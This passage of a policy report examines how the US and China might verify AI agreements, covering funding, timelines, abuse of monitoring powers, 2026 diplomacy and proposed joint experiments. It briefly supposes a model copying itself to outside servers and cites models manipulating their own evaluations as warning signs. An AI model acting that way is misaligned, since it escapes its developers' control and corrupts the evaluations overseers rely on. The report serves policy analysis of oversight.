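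Other countries can help with verification. IFP recommends that the existing network of national AI institutes work with China and others on common verification techniques. Singapore's institute has tested a secret model without seeing its weights, and Britain's took part in the 2024 trial of the same idea. Institutes like these could supply assessors who work for neither rival, and their governments could host neutral data centres.

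Most of this exists only on paper. The table shows where each proposal or fund stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal or fund | Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI budget | IFP | At least $84 million a year | Proposed |
| Verification consortium | IFP | Tens of millions for an ideal test cluster | Proposed |
| DARPA and science foundation programmes | IFP | No figure | Proposed |
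| Verification team in a government AGI project | Hastings-Woodhouse | No figure | Proposed |
| Licensed verification organisations | US House of Representatives | No figure | Bill, not law |
| Research on secure chip enclosures | Baker and colleagues | $4.1 million | Granted in 2024 |
| Research on hardware controls | Baker and colleagues | $2–10 million | Announced in 2025 |

### How much money there is

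The two research funds total between $6.1 million and $14.1 million, all from philanthropists. Lucid Computing's November 2026 funding round adds $13 million, which brings the known total to between $19 million and $27 million over three years. This figure is rough because the second fund also covers hardware work unrelated to verification, and Lucid's investors are paying mainly for a commercial product. It also leaves out Amodo's pilot, the public money behind the institute that will attack Lucid's equipment, and any secret government spending.

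The number of people in the field gives another estimate of yearly spending. IFP puts that number at barely 50 worldwide, even by optimistic measures. If they all worked on verification full time, at $300,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year. Both methods suggest a total of around $10 million to $15 million.

That is very little for a problem of this kind. In 1959, the Berkner panel asked for $18 million a year to improve seismology, about $200 million in today's money. At $2 per chip-hour, all the field's known funding would rent a site of 100,000 H100s for less than six days. Hardware is a particular obstacle, since a rack of the newest chips costs over $3 million. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small data centre secure enough for sensitive government work, which is more than the field is known to have received in total, and $277 million to $345 million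 for a larger one.

Philanthropists can pay for the early research, when nobody knows which designs will work and a few million dollars make a large difference. They could not easily pay for a secure data centre, and a rival state might doubt a system that depended on a few foreign donors. AI companies could help most by lending chips, but an outside group should choose the tests. Governments would have to pay for most of the rest. Two rivals could split the cost of shared facilities equally, as Brazil and Argentina do for their joint nuclear inspection agency, so that neither could control the work by threatening to stop paying.

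### The order of work and how long it might take

Baker and colleagues propose developing and piloting the equipment, then having world-class red teams attack it, and only then manufacturing and installing it. The best attackers and the chip makers have little time, so it makes sense to show them only designs that already work. But leaving the attack until after the pilot can waste money if the design has a basic flaw. In IFP's contest, experts would look for weaknesses on paper before anyone built anything, which would cost little and catch some of these flaws.

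States could start before every part is ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests beginning with cryptographic audit trails and companies' own reports, because new chip features would take a few years to reach enough of the world's hardware. Developers could also notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before providing the chips.

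Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable verification at a small number of key data centres in about a year. More robust systems covering more compute would take one to three years of intense effort. If the crash programme reached ten sites of 100,000 chips each, it would cover only 23 percent of the 4.3 million declared chips in the imaginary ledger.

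These estimates assume that the leading states want verification and that companies let engineers into their buildings. They also assume that a neutral data centre is possible, which is still uncertain. Harack and colleagues warn elsewhere that securing civilian AI data centres against a capable state will take years of sustained work. That is hard to reconcile with a one-year programme, unless the first sites hold only commercial secrets. The one-year estimate is therefore much more believable for civilian sites than for military ones.

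The schedule also leaves little time for failure. Suppose engineers need four months to build a system, a red team needs four months to attack it, and installation takes another four. If the first design survives, the programme takes a year. If the red team breaks it and the engineers start again, the programme takes 20 months, and a second failure extends it to 28. At least one failure seems likely, since nobody has yet built a complete system that withstood a serious attack.

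Experts disagree even more about controls inside the hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic think these could reach production at scale with tens of millions of dollars and two years of work, while the most pessimistic think hardware could never provide useful verification between states. A pilot costing a few million dollars would be worthwhile just to narrow that range. The time needed under any of these estimates won't shrink unless the work is being done. More than a year after the Oxford study appeared, the field has about 50 people, far from the intense effort the study assumed, so a government that wanted working verification in 2028 would have to start expanding the work now.

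### How monitoring powers could be abused

A government could misuse a system that shows what a country's computers are doing, by spying on its citizens or favouring certain companies. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt ordinary users and most researchers. They would also thoroughly vet the monitoring devices and restrict what those devices can record.

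Equipment that can switch chips off is more dangerous than equipment that only reports on them. Under some proposals, a chip would need a regularly renewed digital licence to run at full power. If the Verifier issued the licences, it could threaten to shut down its rival's data centres over an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

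Harack and colleagues describe how cryptography could divide this power among several key holders. Suppose each of five holders is available 99 percent of the time. If all five must approve a licence, approval is possible only 95 percent of the time, and any one of them can block it. If three are enough, approval is almost always possible, but any three acting together control the chips. With two American holders, two Chinese and one neutral, the neutral holder would decide every dispute in which the others voted with their governments. Devices that can report a violation but cannot stop a chip would be safer, where possible.

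A government might also use the data for purposes other than the treaty. IFP recommends an American register of AI chips that would support export controls and intelligence collection as well as verification. One register for all three would be cheaper, but a Chinese company would have little reason to report its chips honestly if the United States could use the same entry to cut off its supplies. A promise to use the data only for the treaty would help a little. It would be better to let inspectors check individual entries against a cryptographic commitment instead of handing over the data.

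Monitoring people would be harder to limit. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might make interviews more reliable, but that governments could abuse it. Harack and colleagues consider using AI systems to watch key staff continuously, and note that the recordings would be extremely valuable to spies. Such a system also could not prove that it was watching everyone who mattered, so the benefit would hardly justify the intrusion.

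Verification could also strengthen the largest companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a licensing scheme under which only certified developers from participating countries could rent large amounts of compute. Whoever controlled certification could keep out new competitors, or whole countries. But IFP warns that a company that automated its own research could gain great economic power over everyone else, and without verification it would be harder to agree on limits that might prevent this.

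The most important safeguard is probably the limit on the scope of monitoring, and it will become harder to keep as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a treaty that began with clusters of 4,000 chips would have to cover clusters of 500 after three years. Governments would then have a genuine safety reason to monitor universities and small companies. Negotiators could let the monitoring powers expire every few years, so that each extension to smaller clusters required a new agreement and public debate about who would be watched.

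## Preparing the ground between the United States and China

The United States and China would have to agree on any joint inspectors or shared data centres, and they have only recently begun to discuss AI regularly.

### What the two governments have agreed

An earlier attempt at talks failed. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi announced that their countries would discuss the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese focused on US export controls. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but they never held another. In late 2024, the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

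President Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but neither government mentioned it in its main written summary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods and two new trade and investment boards. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) gives most space to trade and Taiwan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent broke the news that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI. A Chinese spokesman confirmed it five days after the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but said little about what the dialogue would cover.

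AI entered the official texts in September, when Xi visited Washington. People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of outcomes. The seventh comprises a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", whose next exchange is in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, which Lonergan quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), contains the same two items but uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November".

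"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, yet the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a press release but could create a loophole in a treaty. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a government could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

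Neither government has publicly defined an incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An event earlier in the year shows how hard it could be to define an incident. According to unnamed sources in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from a chatbot. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely. It is unclear whether this would count as an incident, because no model had escaped or attacked anything. Reporting it would also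 have required Washington to admit that it had been preparing to board a Chinese ship.

American and Chinese security experts have proposed a separate military hotline for such cases, but neither government has publicly endorsed it. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to answer it. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

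The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives Bessent's account of a new commitment on military AI. In one interview, Bessent applied it to "any military decisions", to "major military actions" and to the launch of a "major military operation". An inspector would need to know which wording the presidents meant, because the first could cover a drone's choice of target, while the last might cover only the order to begin an attack.

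China's account is vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry said Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but it described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Until both governments publish the same text, the military commitment is best treated as one side's account of a conversation.

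Bessent had also said on 10 November that the two countries would share methods for testing AI models through the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the item closest to verification research, though it is unclear whether their specialists have started work on it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

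### Whether either government wants limits

Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development and include no verification or enforcement. Trump has called concerns about AI safety a "hoax". He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, though he also acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead.

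Chinese leaders speak more warmly about cooperation. In Washington, Xi said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). But neither offered to limit Chinese developers or admit foreign inspectors. If the two countries guarded against each other less, there would presumably also be fewer American chip controls, which is what China has wanted since Geneva. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

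Chinese scholars see both a basis for cooperation and obstacles to it. One analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that both countries have begun to recognise the need to govern the risks of frontier models, and that this shared technical understanding gives them a foundation for working together. Another Fudan analysis stresses that pressure within the United States for tighter chip controls has not eased. It also cites a memorandum in which the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model.

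There is therefore good evidence that neither government currently wants limits. That could change, as the Soviet position on inspections did within a few years under Gorbachev. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued that AI belonged on the agenda because a model built in either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. A serious accident could make that argument much more persuasive.

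### Small steps or a conditional pact

Lonergan thinks the September agreements make more sense as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. These measures are easier to agree on because neither side gives up any capability.

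The incident channel could also give both governments some practice at verification. If an American company's model copied itself to outside servers, Washington could send Beijing an alert and a cryptographic commitment to the company's records of the event. Six months later, it could open some of those records for Beijing to check against the commitment. The Chinese government could do the same after an accident in China. Officials would learn to handle incomplete technical evidence, and the records would not need to reveal how the model was trained. However, states would report their own accidents voluntarily, so the channel would give little practice in catching a state that was hiding something.

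*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. Under the proposal, the two countries would agree on warning signs, and would slow or pause specified kinds of AI development when those signs appeared. The signs might include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, or an unusual rise in compute use. The countries would not try to agree on values or on a permanent speed limit for AI. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

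This is right about trust, because states need evidence of compliance more than they need goodwill. A conditional pact would also be easier to sign, since nobody would have to stop anything immediately. But it would be harder to check than an ordinary limit, because a state that wanted to avoid a pause could hide the warning signs, most of which would appear only in companies' internal records. Of Wagman's examples, only a rise in compute use might be visible in chip registers, satellite images and electricity data. The two countries would have to monitor the other signs continuously, before there was any pause to enforce.

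Small steps are compatible with a conditional pact because they could supply what it needs. Testing specialists could start by agreeing on how to measure one warning sign, such as the share of a company's research that AI systems do. If they could not agree, diplomats would know not to base a pact on that measurement.

### Suspicion about the talks themselves

Some American arguments for talks could put China off. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials saying that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese security official could also use it to justify keeping experts at home.

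In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, favours combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. Narrow talks would give each side less chance to collect intelligence or demand concessions on other subjects. But Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to complain about export controls, and increasing the pressure would add to their complaints.

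Either government could also use verification research to delay. Washington could refuse any limit by arguing that the equipment was unproven. Beijing could argue that new chip controls would endanger a promising joint project. A published budget and end date would make these tactics harder.

Joint experiments would create less risk of spying if they used invented data and gave both sides the results at the same time. Some risk would remain, because a side that wanted to cheat could use the tricks that a detector missed in testing. But both sides would know about the same weaknesses, so neither could assume that it alone knew how to cheat.

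### The Safe AI Forum paper and earlier cooperation

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published a study of US–Chinese verification by Shih and 11 colleagues. The authors draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could achieve together on verification and where the limits lie. They see verification as a way to widen cooperation on cross-border risks and to prepare for more capable AI systems that may call for more ambitious measures.

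The paper also discusses how to organise research and development so that both countries trust it. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe results from a detector that American engineers had built and tested alone, however accurate it was. They would want their own engineers to take part from the beginning, or at least be able to repeat every test.

The methods the paper discusses differ in maturity. According to the paper, finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and industry. This caution is fair, since no US–Chinese pilot has been completed. Chinese scholars were involved, which suggests that researchers in China can discuss the subject openly, although it does not show that their government supports any of the methods.

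Two older projects between the countries' nuclear specialists show what such cooperation can achieve and how it can end. From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and count nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the equipment in Beijing. The demonstration went well, but the exchange stopped soon afterwards, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapons designs.

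The other project lasted longer. China had built small research reactors at home and in several other countries that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons. American and Chinese specialists worked with the IAEA to convert some of them to safer fuel. They finished one in China in 2016, one in Ghana in 2017 and one in Nigeria in 2018, while relations were getting worse. Both governments wanted the dangerous fuel secured, the reactors held no important military secrets, and an international body was involved. AI specialists could look for projects with the same advantages, such as testing verification equipment in a third country on models that anyone can download.

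### Joint work without sensitive technology

American and Chinese AI researchers could begin with work that exposes much less than the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 did.

| Joint work | What each side reveals | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams solve the same test problems | How well its detector works | US limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including rented ones |
| Each country builds the same open design | How accurately its factory makes a simple device | Unpublished technical help may need an export licence |
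| Each side attacks the other's equipment | Some of its methods of attack | Secrecy, and rules on sharing software flaws |
| Scientists meet regularly | Ideas and opinions | Travel restrictions and broad espionage laws |

**Test problems.** An organiser in a third country, such as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, could run a public model on invented prompts and record the work. Most of the records would be honest, but in some the organiser would secretly swap the model or add a forbidden training job. Each team would examine the records with its own detector and commit to its answers before the organiser revealed which records were honest. To show with 95 percent confidence that its detector raises false alarms less than 0.1 percent of the time, a team would have to test it on about 3,000 honest records without a false alarm, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent.

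The teams should also use different chips. China is trying to build its own supply, and Bessent says it has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy. A detector that works only when both sides own the same hardware would be of limited use in a treaty. Records on which the two teams disagreed would be the most useful, because they would show which disputes to expect later.

Both teams would need access to the test machines, but export controls could interfere. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Under such rules, a Chinese team might need permission to log in to a test rack in Singapore, even if it only checked other people's work. The security risk would be small. On the assumptions used for the chip ledger, 64 H100s running for a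 year could perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, or 8 percent of the 10^25 limit in the earlier treaty example. The department could license one named facility, with a cap on its chips and a list of permitted experiments. The organiser could use the verification equipment to check that nobody broke those terms.

In a parallel build, engineers from both countries would publish one design for a simple device, such as one that hashes network traffic. Each country would make 100 of them in its own factory. The other side would choose 50 at random, take some apart and try to defeat the rest. The exchange would reveal deliberate changes and show how often ordinary differences between factories look like tampering, a figure needed to set any sensible standard for inspecting hardware.

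American export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain, so publishing the design would remove much of the difficulty. But the rules can cover unpublished know-how, even when an American engineer explains it to a Chinese colleague inside the United States. Engineers usually solve manufacturing problems in calls and private messages, but in this project they would have to post their questions and answers publicly, which would be slower. They should also use older factories, because American rules restrict helping Chinese plants that make advanced chips.

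Even open designs can become politically controversial. Companies in both countries use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that processors carry out. The organisation behind it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. Three years later, some US lawmakers still called for limits on American work on the standard. A device built to reassure both governments might get more sympathy, but its designers would be wise to ask for a written ruling before starting.

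The two countries could exchange red teams, with a Chinese team attacking American-built equipment and an American team attacking Chinese-built equipment. This would be more convincing than any test a country ran on its own equipment, but neither government would want to show its best attacks. Legal restrictions are a further problem. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and bars people from giving information about unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese team could therefore tell the American manufacturer what it had found, but perhaps not the neutral organiser. American export rules restrict the supply of some hacking tools to Chinese government users.

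The organiser could reduce the problem by becoming the equipment's legal manufacturer, so that both teams were allowed to report flaws to it. It would then tell both governments about each flaw on the same day. If the equipment existed only for these tests, a flaw that leaked early would do little damage.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the Safe AI Forum, have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for states to support research on verification. Scientists cannot commit their governments, but they can write definitions that officials later borrow. For example, they could draft a list of 20 hypothetical accidents and say which ones should trigger an alert through the new channel. If Chinese and American experts disagreed about five of them, the governments could discuss those five at their next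 meeting.

Researchers also face legal risks. When the two countries renewed their general agreement on science and technology in December 2024, they narrowed it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, so work on AI verification would probably have no official protection. China's anti-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that concern national security but does not define them precisely, so a Chinese engineer could not be sure whether it was safe to mention a domestic chip's failure rate. In the United States, a Justice Department programme against Chinese spying led to charges against several academics in cases that later collapsed. A list of permitted topics, signed by both governments, would protect participants better than a general statement in favour of dialogue.

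All four kinds of work need stable rules that outlast a diplomatic thaw. An expert contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that Washington had eased some controls on chips such as the H200. By November Washington was tightening controls again, and analysts quoted by CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. An 18-month project could easily run into several such changes. Its licences should cover the whole period and let the teams finish experiments they have started if a government withdraws.

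### What other countries could contribute

Singapore is a good place to start. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to draw up shared priorities for AI safety research, and its institute has experience testing a secret model. Switzerland has long hosted negotiations, including the 2024 talks. A host would have to promise both teams equal access, and keep that promise even if one of its larger trading partners objected.

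Friendly countries could also rehearse a full agreement before the United States and China do. Britain and Japan, for instance, could each declare a small cluster, exchange inspectors and try to cheat, much as Britain and Norway practised inspecting a warhead. They would find many of the ordinary faults in the procedure without risking a diplomatic crisis. If they invited American and Chinese observers, both governments could watch it before deciding whether to take part.

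Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. Their sales records, which the United States and China lack, could help inspectors work out how many AI chips exist. The records of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC are among the most valuable, but Beijing would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. TSMC might instead deposit commitments to its production figures with an independent accountant, who could answer specific questions from inspectors. TSMC would still need to protect its customers' secrets, and the Taiwanese government would want a say in what the company disclosed.

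Other countries with large data centres would be more willing to admit inspectors if they had helped design the system, since an agreement written only by the United States and China could look like an attempt to keep everyone else behind in AI.
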